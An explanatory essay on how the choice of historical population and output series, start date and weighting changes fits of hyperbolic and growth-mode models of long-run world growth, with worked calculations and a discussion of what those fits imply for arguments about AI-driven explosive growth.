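# How the choice of data, start date and weighting changes fits of long-run growth models

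## What is being fitted, and which numbers come out

Long-run growth models are short equations that describe how the world's population or economy has grown over thousands of years. Researchers fit them to estimates of world population or of gross world product (GWP), the world's total economic output in a year, adjusted for prices. They mainly want the models to capture the acceleration of growth. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates that the earliest doublings may have taken millennia.

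Growth at a constant percentage rate cannot produce that pattern. Some researchers instead fit a single law in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. Others fit a few long eras, each with its own steady growth rate. The single law gives an exponent and a date at which the curve reaches infinity, while the eras give the dates of the transitions between them. People cite these numbers in arguments about whether AI could speed growth up again, but they depend on the choice of data, start date and weighting.

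### A growth rate that depends on size

The single law is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is the size of the population or economy, s sets the overall pace, and B is the growth exponent. Suppose the economy becomes 100 times larger. With B = 0 its growth rate stays where it was, which is ordinary exponential growth. With B = 0.5 the growth rate rises tenfold, and with B = 1 it rises a hundredfold.

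Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, so any B above 0 qualifies. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth that follows this particular power law, and it reaches infinity at a finite date. (Not every accelerating curve does. Roodman describes a model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which growth can quicken forever without ever arriving at infinity.)

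Some authors use "hyperbolic" only for B = 1. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examines a "Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis" under which the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy from the Neolithic Revolution until the 20th century. This narrower definition matters because evidence against B = 1 may not rule out B = 0.5, which also sends the curve to infinity.

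To see why, write the growth rate as (dy/dt)/y, so that the law becomes dy/dt = s × y^(1+B). Now track x = y^(−B) instead of y. By the chain rule,

dx/dt = −B × y^(−B−1) × dy/dt = −sB

The right-hand side is a constant. So x falls in a straight line and hits zero at some date tc, which means x = sB(tc − t). Converting back to y gives

y = (sB(tc − t))^(−1/B)

As t approaches tc the bracket shrinks to nothing and y grows without limit. That date, tc, is the singularity date.

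Putting the solution back into the growth law produces a very handy identity. Since y^B = 1/(sB(tc − t)), the growth rate is 1/(B(tc − t)), and therefore

time left to the singularity = 1 / (B × current fitted growth rate)

Both s and the size of the economy have dropped out. Here is what the identity implies for an economy whose fitted growth rate is 3% a year:

| B | Growth rate once the economy has doubled | Years until it has doubled | Years until the singularity |
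|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 23 | never |
| 0.5 | 4.2% | 20 | 67 |
| 0.55 | 4.4% | 19 | 61 |
| 1 | 6.0% | 17 | 33 |

With B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 33 years. Raising B from 0.55 to 1 brings the singularity forward by 27 years but changes the time to the next doubling by only about two years. These curves are hard to tell apart over a single doubling, especially with noisy data. Estimating B precisely requires data over a wide range of sizes, which means relying on old estimates.

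One trap is that the growth rate in the identity belongs to the fitted curve, which may differ from the rate the world is actually recording. Roodman estimates B = 0.55 and a median singularity date of 2047, looking forward from 2019. A 28-year wait with that exponent corresponds to fitted growth of about 6.5% a year. Actual growth between 2000 and 2019 averaged about 3.7%. Plug that in instead and the wait is 50 years, which moves the date to about 2069. (Roodman's model includes random shocks and a small depreciation term, so the identity holds only approximately for it, but the discrepancy is far too big for that to explain.)

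### Growth modes and the dates between them

The rival description drops the single law. A growth mode is a long period with one roughly constant exponential growth rate, such as hunting, farming or industry. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the best-known version. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper that later writers usually date to its 2000 revision, adds several exponentials together:

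y = a₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each D is a doubling time and each a is a starting size. The faster-growing terms start much smaller, but each eventually overtakes the one before it. The mode boundary is the date when the new term becomes the largest. In Hanson's four-term fit, hunting doubles every 230,000 years. Farming becomes the largest term around 4700 BCE and doubles every 860 years. A mode with no obvious name follows in 1730, doubling every 58 years, and industry follows in 1903, doubling every 15 years.

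Taken literally, a sum of this kind requires every mode to have existed from the beginning. Extrapolated back from 1730, the 58-year mode is roughly one part in 230 million of the farming economy by the year 1. About 170 million people were alive then, so the mode would be less than one person's output. It makes more sense to treat the early part of each term as a way to get the takeover date right than as a description of anything that existed in Roman times.

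A plain sum also fixes how abrupt each transition between modes is. To let this vary, Hanson combines two modes, x and y, using a constant-elasticity form, (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), with an extra parameter a. Setting a = 1 gives the plain sum. A larger a makes the transition sharper, and a value near 0 spreads it over a long period. Hanson prefers this version, which needs only three modes, although it moves the start of industry by more than a century.

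A finite number of exponentials never reaches infinity, so this description has no singularity date, but it can still forecast very rapid growth. Hanson calculates that if the next transition resembles the earlier ones, it could come within a century and bring a doubling time measured in weeks.

### Three ways to fit the curve

The oldest approach fits a curve against time. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the hyperbolic solution to about 2,000 years of world population estimates, using least squares, which chooses the parameters that minimise the sum of the squared errors. Their B was very close to 1, and their fit put the singularity on Friday 13 November 2026. The projection soon went off track. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language companion to the technical paper, that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968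 and had since halved. Once tc is fixed, the logarithm of y is a straight line against the logarithm of tc − t, with slope −1/B, so hyperbolic fits tend to appear as straight lines on graphs that count time backwards from the singularity.

Hanson also fits a curve against time. The drawback is that its prediction for each date doesn't account for how far the population was from the curve at earlier dates. If a plague kills a large part of the population, growth restarts from a lower base, and the population may stay below its old path for centuries. The fit treats the gaps at later dates as separate errors.

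Regressing growth rates on size avoids this. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, uses a population series going back a million years to calculate average growth rates between consecutive estimates, and pairs each rate with the population at the start of its interval. The motive is a theory in which more people means more potential inventors and better technology feeds more people, so population grows at a rate proportional to its level, which makes B = 1. Kremer then estimates the exponent instead of fixing it at 1, using nonlinear least squares, which applies the same squared-error principle to an equation that isn't a straight line. Four versions of the regression give exponents from 0.91 to 1.43. Since every interval starts from the population recorded at that time, a plague lowers the growth rate for one interval, and the next starts from the reduced population.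 The singularity date is not a parameter in this regression and has to be calculated from the fitted equation.

Roodman objects that such a regression makes inconsistent assumptions about the errors for intervals of different lengths. A good harvest or an epidemic early in an interval changes the population, which changes its growth for the rest of the interval. If five-year growth has a simple random error, then ten-year growth does not have the simple error that the regression assumes. This could matter a good deal, because the intervals range from a decade to hundreds of thousands of years.

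Roodman's remedy is a diffusion model, a growth equation with random shocks at every instant. Given GWP at one date, the model gives a probability distribution for GWP at the next date in the series, however far away that is. Roodman fits it by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters under which the observed series would have been most probable. In one of Roodman's twenty sample runs of the fitted model from 10,000 BCE, the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE. Because the explosion date varies, the singularity date in this kind of model is a median.

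The preferred fit uses 36 observations and gives B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. The 95% range extends 16 years either side of the 2047 median. Both margins reflect only uncertainty in the parameter estimates. They exclude the spread of individual runs around the median and any error in the model's structure. They also apply to only one data series, with one start date and one set of weights.

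### Why the fits matter in arguments about AI

Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the equation omits something, such as finite natural resources, that would start to matter as growth took off. The practical question is whether growth could become several times faster than today's. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defines "explosive growth" as more than 30% a year and asks whether GWP could grow that fast by 2100. The identity implies that a hyperbolic curve growing at 3% a year today reaches 30% in about 55 years if B = 0.55, and in 30 years if B = 1.

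Davidson contrasts this with the record of the richest economies, where output per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years with no sign of acceleration. The proposed explanation for the difference is a feedback loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began having fewer children as output rose. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, extra output could buy extra AI systems, and the loop might start again. A good hyperbolic fit to the centuries before 1880 is evidence that the loop once operated.

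Garfinkel disputes this evidence, finding very little support for a long-standing hyperbolic trend in a range of population and archaeological datasets. Garfinkel considers a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution at least as consistent with the record. If that is right, there is less reason to expect another growth explosion.

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky argues that the AI argument would weaken somewhat but survive if Garfinkel were right. The theoretical case for the loop doesn't depend on ancient data, and a history of distinct modes leaves room for another, faster one. That seems fair, though Karnofsky concedes that new modes have no strong reason to arrive on any particular schedule. Hanson's forecast extrapolates from two or three past transitions.

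Each of these fits uses a few dozen data points, with 54 in Hanson, 36 in Roodman and 38 population figures in Kremer. Eleven of Kremer's figures cover the million years before the year 1, while twelve fall between 1800 and 1990. The early figures are largely guesswork, and GWP before modern times is mostly a population guess multiplied by an income per person close to subsistence.

A crude calculation on Kremer's table shows how much the start date affects B. Two rows are enough to estimate B, which is the logarithm of the factor by which the growth rate changed divided by the logarithm of the factor by which population changed. Between 10,000 BCE and 1960, population rose from 4 million to 3 billion, a factor of 755, and its growth rate rose from 0.0045% to 2.0% a year, a factor of 448. So B = ln 448 / ln 755, or about 0.92. Starting from 5000 BCE, when the population was 5 million and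 growing at 0.034% a year, gives 0.64, and starting from the year 1 gives 1.25. For a quantity now growing at 3% a year, these three values of B imply a singularity in 36, 52 and 27 years, respectively.

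## Where the population and output figures come from

Researchers can choose from more than a dozen published population series, but most of the early figures come from a few older works, so switching series may change the data very little. The output series have the same weakness because they are built from the same population figures.

### Population since 10,000 BCE

The most important source is the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones were frank about the quality of their numbers, writing that they haven't just "pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." The book has estimates for most countries, some starting in 400 BCE, and rougher world totals back to 10,000 BCE.

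Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, tries to reconstruct how McEvedy and Jones made their population estimates. Where a country had an early census, they worked backwards from it. Elsewhere they often seem to have picked a growth rate first and derived the population from that. In their figures, England gains exactly 750,000 people in each half of the 17th century, and Austria gains 250,000 every 50 years from 1650 to 1800. For 35% of countries, the growth between the years 1 and 1000 is identical. They also tended to judge what kind of economy a place had and how many people it could support. They say there is really nothing on which to base a calculation for the Maghreb before the 19th century, but they give figures anyway.

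According to Newberry's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Kremer's population series uses McEvedy and Jones for most dates, United Nations figures from 1920, and a few estimates for dates before 10,000 BCE that Edward Deevey published in 1960. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces all the figures between 10,000 and 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. These are seven of Kremer's 38 figures, and they cover most of the history of farming.

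The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben produced a partly separate series, starting in 400 BCE. He did not have the time or means to look for new evidence, so he collected published figures for each country, drew a curve through them in light of the country's history, and extended the curve into the past. Massimo Livi-Bacci later reused Biraben's early figures.

HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, was built to reconstruct past land use. Its population figures before 1950 come largely from McEvedy and Jones, Livi-Bacci and the economic historian Angus Maddison, according to *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017). Maddison in turn relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for dates before 1500. HYDE is therefore less independent than it looks, although its population maps and separate time series for each province make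 it seem the most independent source. Newberry considers it essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones apart from better recent data and some subnational estimates. *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget* (Klein Goldewijk, 2025) released version 3.5, with updated historical population estimates. Comparing its world totals with the old ones would show whether switching to it changes the world population data.

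Another reason Roodman avoids HYDE's population figures is that HYDE's main contribution seems to be interpolation. Filling in values between two estimates is useful for climate modelling, but in a growth fit it repeats a single observed growth rate several times.

Some of the population figures in DeLong (1998), the first attempt to estimate world output over a million years, are probably interpolations too. DeLong labels the population column as Kremer's, but it has 56 dates and Kremer's series has 38. Several of the extra figures lie midway between their neighbours. For example, the population is 190 million in 400, 195 million in 500 and 200 million in 600, and the figure for 900 is halfway between those for 800 and 1000. If these are interpolations, DeLong's series contains hardly any more information than Kremer's. Hanson's 54 data points come mostly from DeLong's list.

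| Series | Where the early figures come from | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Deevey | Assumed population densities | Three estimates before 10,000 BCE |
| McEvedy and Jones | Earlier authors, assumed growth rates and densities | Estimates by country |
| Biraben | Published figures, with curves extended backwards | A partly separate set of judgements |
| Kremer | Deevey, then McEvedy and Jones | A continuous series |
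| DeLong's population column | Kremer | 18 more dates, some apparently interpolated |
| Maddison | Mostly McEvedy and Jones before 1500 | Revisions for some countries |
| HYDE | McEvedy and Jones, Maddison, Livi-Bacci | Maps, even spacing and error ranges |

Maddison's revisions count as new data, at least in places. Guinnane finds that Maddison changed 23% of McEvedy and Jones's population figures for the year 1000, including doubling the one for Peru, and 40% of those for 1500.

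### Why agreement between the series is weak evidence

Published world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, according to Roodman. DeLong also found them close together, except around 5000 BCE, where one author's estimate is about eight times the others. DeLong warned that agreement between the estimates doesn't show that they are correct.

These authors copied and adjusted each other's population figures, so agreement within 30% among a dozen estimates is less impressive than it would be if each team had counted separately. McEvedy and Jones acknowledge that their agreement with earlier totals is largely by construction. A mistake in their figure for the year 1 can reappear in Kremer, DeLong and HYDE, so getting a similar exponent from all of these series is not evidence that the figure is correct.

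Shared assumptions about growth are even more of a problem, since growth is what the models are supposed to explain. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for the year 1 partly by arguing that it fits an exponentially rising curve better. The demographers John Caldwell and Thomas Schindlmayr call this "a dangerous circularity". Biraben complained that most authors assume more or less regular exponential growth for the ancient period. A researcher who then fits an exponential farming era to the figures will partly recover that assumption. Inferring population from the type of economy causes a similar problem, because the numbers will tend to jump wherever the author thinks farming replaced hunting.

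A reader commenting on Garfinkel's document points out that the apparent speed-up in population growth after the year 1 is also sensitive to an error of a factor of 1.5 in that year's population. In Kremer's series, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth increases from 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the population in the year 1 were 1.5 times as large, or 255 million, growth would instead fall from 0.042% to 0.034%. Even a 30% increase, to 221 million, would remove most of the acceleration.

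Rounding adds a smaller error. McEvedy and Jones round totals above 100 million to the nearest 5 million. Their figures of 190 million for AD 400 and 200 million for AD 600 imply growth of 0.026% a year, but the unrounded figures could imply anything from 0.013% to 0.038%. Guinnane objects that the rounding gets coarser as populations get larger, which violates the usual assumption that measurement errors are unrelated to the true value. The errors also distort growth regressions, because an overestimate at one date raises the measured growth rate for the interval before it and lowers the rate for the interval after.

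Independent kinds of evidence exist, but nobody has built a usable world series from them. Newberry explains that geneticists can infer past population changes from the ages and spread of mutations, and archaeologists can count bones, tools and pots. The genetic methods are still too crude for this purpose, and the archaeological record is too patchy to cover the world over many millennia. Such evidence can still support broader claims. For example, one genetic study found that population grew about five times faster with agriculture than in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. This is good evidence that the pace changed, but it doesn't provide a world total for any date.

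### How uncertain the totals are

Roodman reports the HYDE database's published uncertainty ranges for five dates. Applying them to DeLong's population column gives the limits below.

| Year | HYDE range | Population (millions) | Implied limits (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | ±1% | 6,272 | 6,209–6,335 |
| 1900 | ±5% | 1,625 | 1,544–1,706 |
| 1700 | ±25% | 610 | 458–763 |
| 1 CE | ±75% | 170 | 43–298 |
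| 10,000 BCE | ±100% | 4 | 0–8 |

HYDE gives ranges for only some dates, and Roodman fills in the others by drawing straight lines between them. This makes the range for the year 1000 about ±46%. He uses the results as weights. HYDE's ranges have no stated probability, so reading them as 95% intervals would be a mistake.

The ranges are also an odd shape for quantities that grow by multiplication. At ±75%, the true population could be 1.75 times the estimate or a quarter of it. At ±100% the lower limit is zero, and it's impossible to calculate a growth rate from a starting population of zero. (HYDE's own central estimate for 10,000 BCE is 4.4 million, with limits of under 10,000 people and 8.9 million.)

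Growth rates are much less certain than the table might suggest. The central figures imply growth of 0.075% a year between the years 1 and 1700. Combining the highest starting population with the lowest final one gives 0.025%, and the opposite combination gives 0.17%. These extremes differ by a factor of almost seven, even over 17 centuries.

### The dispute over figures before 10,000 BCE

For the Palaeolithic, researchers have very little beyond assumed densities. Deevey put the human population at 125,000 in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. The figure for 300,000 BCE comes from multiplying an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres by 0.012 people per square kilometre. Newberry notes that McEvedy and Jones based their estimates for this era partly on the density of present-day gorilla populations.

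Kremer joins Deevey's last figure, for 25,000 BCE, to the McEvedy and Jones estimate of 4 million in 10,000 BCE. The growth rate between these dates therefore partly reflects the difference between two methods of guessing. If the true population in 25,000 BCE was 20% higher than Deevey thought, there was no growth over the next 15,000 years.

Hanson drops Deevey's numbers, calling them "forty year old speculations", and uses two others instead. The first, from a genetic study by John Hawks and colleagues, is about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE. (Roodman gives Hanson's figure as 20,000.) The second, from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, is half a million people at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Hanson enters this estimate at 750,000 BCE.

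Growth from 10,000 people to half a million in 1.25 million years means a doubling about every 220,000 years, close to the 230,000 years of Hanson's fitted hunting mode. That fitted doubling time depends heavily on these two population figures, because the data contain little else to determine it. Hawks and colleagues say only that they can't reject exponential growth between 2 million BCE and 10,000 BCE, which is weaker than finding evidence for it.

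Roodman doubts that either replacement is an improvement. The genetic evidence concerns the size of the breeding population from which people today descend, but the model requires a count of everyone alive at the time, including groups that may have left no descendants.

Weiss's figure seems to contain an arithmetic mistake. The paper assumes an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres and a density of 0.28 people per square kilometre, which multiply to 9.65 million people instead of the published half a million. When Roodman wrote to Weiss about it, Weiss was quick to assume that the paper had an error. It isn't clear which number is wrong. If 9.65 million were correct, more people would have been alive then than in 10,000 BCE. If the density should have been 0.028, the total is about 1 million, still twice the published figure. A total of half a million requires a density of about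 0.0145, close to the one Deevey used for 300,000 BCE.

Roodman goes back to Deevey's numbers because nobody has clearly improved on them. That seems a reasonable choice between two poor options, but the figures still aren't good evidence.

### DeLong's route from population to output

Researchers need income per person to calculate output from population. Maddison's 1995 estimates of world income began in 1820, and DeLong extended them backwards using population growth.

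DeLong noticed that between the early 19th century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. The fit was close, with an adjusted R² of 0.84. DeLong interpreted this in Malthusian terms, in which people who earn more than they need to survive have more surviving children. If that relationship also held earlier, population growth can be used to estimate income in those earlier periods.

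The calculation for the year 1 starts from a base of $340, DeLong's income figure for 1 million BCE, because population was hardly growing then. The population column implies annual growth of 0.063% from 200 BCE to the year 1, 0.045% from 1 to 14, and 0.057% from 14 to 200, for an average of 0.055%. Multiplying 0.055 by $1,165 gives $64, and adding the base gives $404, the figure in DeLong's table. With a population of 170 million, world output comes to about $69 billion.

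DeLong then makes an optional adjustment for new kinds of goods. Someone with a modern income who could only buy things that existed in 1800 would be much worse off, but standard measures of real income do not account for this. In some growth models, the right measure of output is purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods available. DeLong estimated that about three-quarters of spending goes on goods that did not exist in 1800, and inferred that the number of kinds had risen fourfold. DeLong calls the choice somewhat arbitrary and also publishes a series without it, named "ex-Nordhaus" after William Nordhaus, the economist whose work inspired the adjustment.

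A third version holds income constant before 1500, an approach DeLong attributes to Maddison, and keeps the new-goods adjustment. These are the three versions of income per person, in 1990 dollars:

| Year | Preferred | Ex-Nordhaus | Constant before 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 93 | 344 | 115 |
| 1 CE | 109 | 404 | 115 |
| 1000 | 133 | 494 | 115 |
| 1500 | 138 | 512 | 115 |
| 1800 | 195 | 722 | 210 |
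| 1900 | 679 | 1,263 | 679 |
| 2000 | 6,539 | 6,103 | 6,539 |

The early figures in the preferred version look implausibly low because the series must match the standard one in 1990. The adjustment matters for growth models because it raises average output growth between 1800 and 2000 from 2.0% to 2.7% a year but leaves earlier growth unchanged. Hanson uses the preferred version, whereas Newberry considers the ex-Nordhaus series the most accurate.

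Up to 1500, the output figures in the constant-income version are population multiplied by $115, so their growth rates are the same as those in the population series.

### Roodman's objections and alternative

Roodman objects mainly to DeLong's extrapolation. DeLong estimated the link between income and population growth in a period when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions, then applied it to a period when those conditions still prevailed. The link might have been quite different then.

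Some of the details are also questionable. The regression includes interpolated values, and it pairs income in 1800 with population growth over the next 50 years but income in 1960 with growth over the next five. The averaging ignores the length of each interval, so in the example above the 13 years from 1 to 14 count as much as the two centuries before them. The population figure for the year 14 is also close to what linear interpolation between the years 1 and 200 would give.

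Maddison's later estimates provide a partial check on DeLong's. In them, income per person falls from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rises to $566 in 1500. DeLong's method gives a large rise followed by a slight one over the same periods. The difference counts against DeLong only to the extent that Maddison's figures are better, and many of those are assumptions too. A review of Maddison's book *The World Economy* gives examples. Maddison assumed that income per person grew by 0.17% a year from 1500 to 1820 in Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden, or 72% in total, and that it was $400 in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in 1500, 1600 and 1700.

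DeLong uses population growth to estimate income, and then uses income to estimate output. This is another problem for anyone fitting growth against size, because the size of the economy partly depends on the growth rate it is supposed to explain.

Roodman also leaves out the new-goods adjustment, because it starts in 1800 and the range and quality of goods improved before then as well. Roodman has no way to measure those earlier gains.

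The alternative series uses Maddison's income estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards, and assumes a subsistence income of $400 in 10,000 BCE and earlier. Between these dates, up to 1500, Roodman moves the logarithm of income in proportion to the logarithm of population. For example, Kremer's series has 50 million people in 1000 BCE. Measured in logarithms, population had by then completed 67% of its rise from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1. Roodman therefore gives income 67% of its logarithmic rise from $400 to $467 over the same period, which makes it about $444 in 1000 BCE.

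This is simpler than DeLong's method and easier to check, but it makes early output even more dependent on population. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, population grows 42-fold while income per person rises only 17%. Under the interpolation rule, output growth in every interval of that period is 1.04 times population growth, so an output fit can't provide an independent check on a population fit for those years.

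The rule can also get the direction of short-term changes wrong. Historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, because fewer people shared the same land, but in Roodman's world series income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. In DeLong's ex-Nordhaus series it rises from $331 to $476, which is closer to the historians' view, but much of that rise comes from averaging in the population recovery of the next two centuries.

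### Later releases and models of measurement error

Maddison died in 2010, and the Maddison Project at the University of Groningen continues his work. GGDC's *Maddison Project Database 2023* covers 169 countries up to 2022 and was still the latest release in June 2026, according to freerangestats.info's *Long term economic growth rates* (2026). According to GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), the database includes estimates for 13 countries from centuries before the Industrial Revolution, and the world economy began to accelerate only after 1820.

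A newer release doesn't always improve the world series. Roodman used the project's 2014 revisions for Western Europe but still based his world totals on Maddison's 2010 figures, because the revisions had none. Newberry found that adding up the project's regions gave odd results, as if some parts of the world were missing. The country data start no earlier than the year 1, so an update can't improve the figures for the ten millennia before that.

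Some changes between releases are only changes of unit. Converting 1990 dollars to 2011 dollars by multiplying every figure by the same number doesn't change B or the singularity date, because s adjusts to compensate. But changing the benchmark, the year in which researchers compare price levels across countries, can alter the relative size of poor and rich economies and therefore how much each contributes to world growth. Bolt and van Zanden, in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, analyse the biases that come with several benchmarks, including those for 1990 and 2011.

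Even modern output figures can be far off. *Latent Estimation of GDP, GDP per capita, and Population* (Fariss, Crabtree and colleagues, 2017) cites Nigeria, whose estimated GDP rose by 89% when statisticians updated the base year for weighting its industries. HYDE's ±1% error margin for the year 2000 applies to population, so it doesn't include errors of this kind.

Fariss and colleagues try to estimate the errors directly. Their model treats each published dataset as an imperfect measurement of a country's true GDP, GDP per person and population, which are unobserved, and uses the years before and after to fill gaps. It produces a prediction interval for each of 35,299 combinations of country and year between 1500 and 2015, including 16,145 that previously had no data. Before fitting the model, the researchers removed values that the original authors had interpolated or taken from other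 datasets in the collection, which removes some of the copying between datasets.

The model can't account for all the uncertainty in the data. Datasets that rely on the same old guess will still agree with each other, so the model's intervals may be too narrow where the evidence is thinnest. The model also starts in 1500 and gives estimates by country. A researcher who wanted world totals would have to add these up, and errors shared by many countries would not cancel out.

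## Refitting with a different series

Roodman tested whether uncertainty in the historical data changes a growth model's results by fitting one diffusion model to several versions of the record. The paper appeared on arXiv in May 2026 but is dated June 2020, and its data end in 2019, so none of these fits includes the pandemic or later years.

A new series can move the singularity date by changing B or by changing the fitted growth rate at the end of the series. The identity from the first section, time left = 1 / (B × fitted growth rate), separates the two effects. Given a published B and a median date, it also gives the growth rate that must go with them:

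| Data | B | Median date | Years left | Implied growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's series to 2000 | 0.595 | 2031 | 31 | 5.4% |
| DeLong's series to 2000 | 0.517 | 2022 | 22 | 8.8% |
| Roodman's series to 2019 | 0.552 | 2047 | 28 | 6.5% |
| Same, early figures shifted down | 0.492 | 2050 | 31 | 6.6% |
| Same, early figures shifted up | 0.616 | 2043 | 24 | 6.8% |

The last column is approximate, since the identity holds only roughly for Roodman's model.

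### Swapping in DeLong's output series

For this comparison, Roodman stopped both series in 2000. DeLong's series gives an earlier singularity despite a lower exponent B, because its fitted growth rate in 2000 is higher, at 8.8% rather than 5.4%. The lower B alone would have lengthened the wait from 2000 to the singularity from 31 years to 36.

The most likely cause is DeLong's adjustment for new kinds of goods, which adds an extra fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000. Roodman doesn't state which version of DeLong's series the test used, but he criticises the adjusted one. A rough calculation shows how the adjustment could have both effects.

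In Roodman's series, output grows about 23,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2000. With B = 0.595, the growth rate rises by a factor of 23,000^0.595, or about 390. With the extra fourfold increase, output grows 92,000-fold, and average growth since 1800 rises from 2.0% to 2.7% a year, a factor of 1.35. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of about 530 instead of 390, and B falls to ln 530 / ln 92,000, or 0.55. The fitted growth rate in 2000 becomes 1.35 × 5.4%, or 7.3%, which leaves 25 years until the model's output becomes infinite.

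The adjustment alone would lower B to about 0.55 and bring the date forward to 2025, accounting for more than half of each change. The rest presumably comes from DeLong's different estimates of early income and the extra dates in that series.

Part of the nine-year difference therefore depends on whether a measure of output should count the arrival of new goods, rather than on what happened in the past. The 2022 date has also passed, but it was only a median, so the fitted model gave a 50% chance of a later explosion.

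The version of DeLong's series without the adjustment gives a similar exponent. *Historical economic growth trends*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, finds that doubling the world economy multiplies absolute growth by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75. Absolute growth is proportional to y^(1+B), so B is between 0.5 and 0.75.

The page also extrapolates singularity dates from different periods, which would all give about the same date if history followed one hyperbola. Growth between the years 0 and 500 gives dates between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 gives about 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 gives the late 20th century. These dates differ by up to four centuries, so the small standard errors on Roodman's dates depend heavily on assuming that a single law holds throughout.

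### Moving every figure in the same direction

Roodman also tested the effect of errors in the early figures, using the HYDE uncertainty range. He multiplied every output figure by e^(−h), where h is the HYDE margin for that date, and refitted the model, then did the same with e^(+h). In 10,000 BCE h is 1, so the first figure in the series, $1.6 billion, becomes either $0.6 billion or $4.3 billion. Today h is 0.01, so modern figures move by about 1%. Subtracting a margin of 100% would reduce the first figure to zero, which the exponential avoids.

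Neither shift makes much difference. Each changes B by about 0.06, a little more than its standard error, and the median date by three or four years. The table shows that the fitted growth rate in 2019 stays close to 6.5%, so the date changes mainly because B does.

B changes because the shift alters the range of sizes in the data. With a smaller early economy, output has grown 2.7 times as much since then, but the growth rate has risen by about the same factor as before the shift. A similar rise in the growth rate over a wider range of sizes gives a lower exponent. If the growth rate rose by exactly the same factor, B would fall to 0.505 with the downward shift and rise to 0.608 with the upward one, close to Roodman's 0.492 and 0.616.

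The test is much weaker as a check on growth rates, because errors in the same direction at two dates largely cancel when growth between them is calculated. The HYDE margins are 75% for the year 1 and about 46% for the year 1000. Shifting both figures down adds 0.03 percentage points to annual growth between those dates. If the first figure were too high by its full margin and the second too low by its own, correcting them would add 0.12 points. Output in Roodman's series grows at only 0.043% a year over the same period, so correcting errors in opposite directions could make growth negative or nearly quadruple it. A harder test would draw a separate error for each date, refit the model and repeat this many times.

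Davidson overstates how reassuring Roodman's checks were, writing that alternative datasets and the HYDE shifts all moved the median date of explosive growth by less than five years. That's right for the HYDE shifts, but the DeLong swap moved the singularity date by nine years. Davidson's date is the first year with growth above 30%, but this doesn't explain the discrepancy, because by the identity that year comes about six years before the singularity in both fits.

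Davidson's refits shorten the series instead of replacing it, so they belong with the choice of start date. But Davidson also argues that data errors can undermine the case for a hyperbolic model without changing its forecast much. Growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE, and a hyperbolic model fitted to that history would still predict an explosion because growth was far slower then than it is now. A predicted explosion date that stays stable across refits is therefore poor evidence that growth accelerated before 1600.

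### One wrong figure

Unlike the HYDE shifts, an error in the population figure for a single date can distort the growth rate. If the figure is wrong by a factor f, the growth rate over the next T years is wrong by ln f / T. For a factor of 1.5 and a thousand years, the error is 0.4055 / 1,000, or about 0.04% a year.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the earlier warning about such an error in the year 1 population in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. The standard estimates of 170 million people in the year 1 and 265 million in the year 1000 give growth of 0.044% a year, so the possible error is about as large as the measured rate. Correcting the year 1 population in either direction gives the growth rates below. The last column is a rough B for the farming era, calculated from the two growth rates and the populations at the start of the two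 periods.

| Population in the year 1 | Growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth, 1 to 1000 CE | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 0.085% | 0.28 |
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.044% | 0.05 |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.004% | −0.57 |

The earlier growth rate hardly changes, because the error is spread over ten thousand years. The later rate ranges from almost zero to twice the standard estimate. Even the standard figures give a B close to zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth. A factor of 1.5 is well within the HYDE range for that date.

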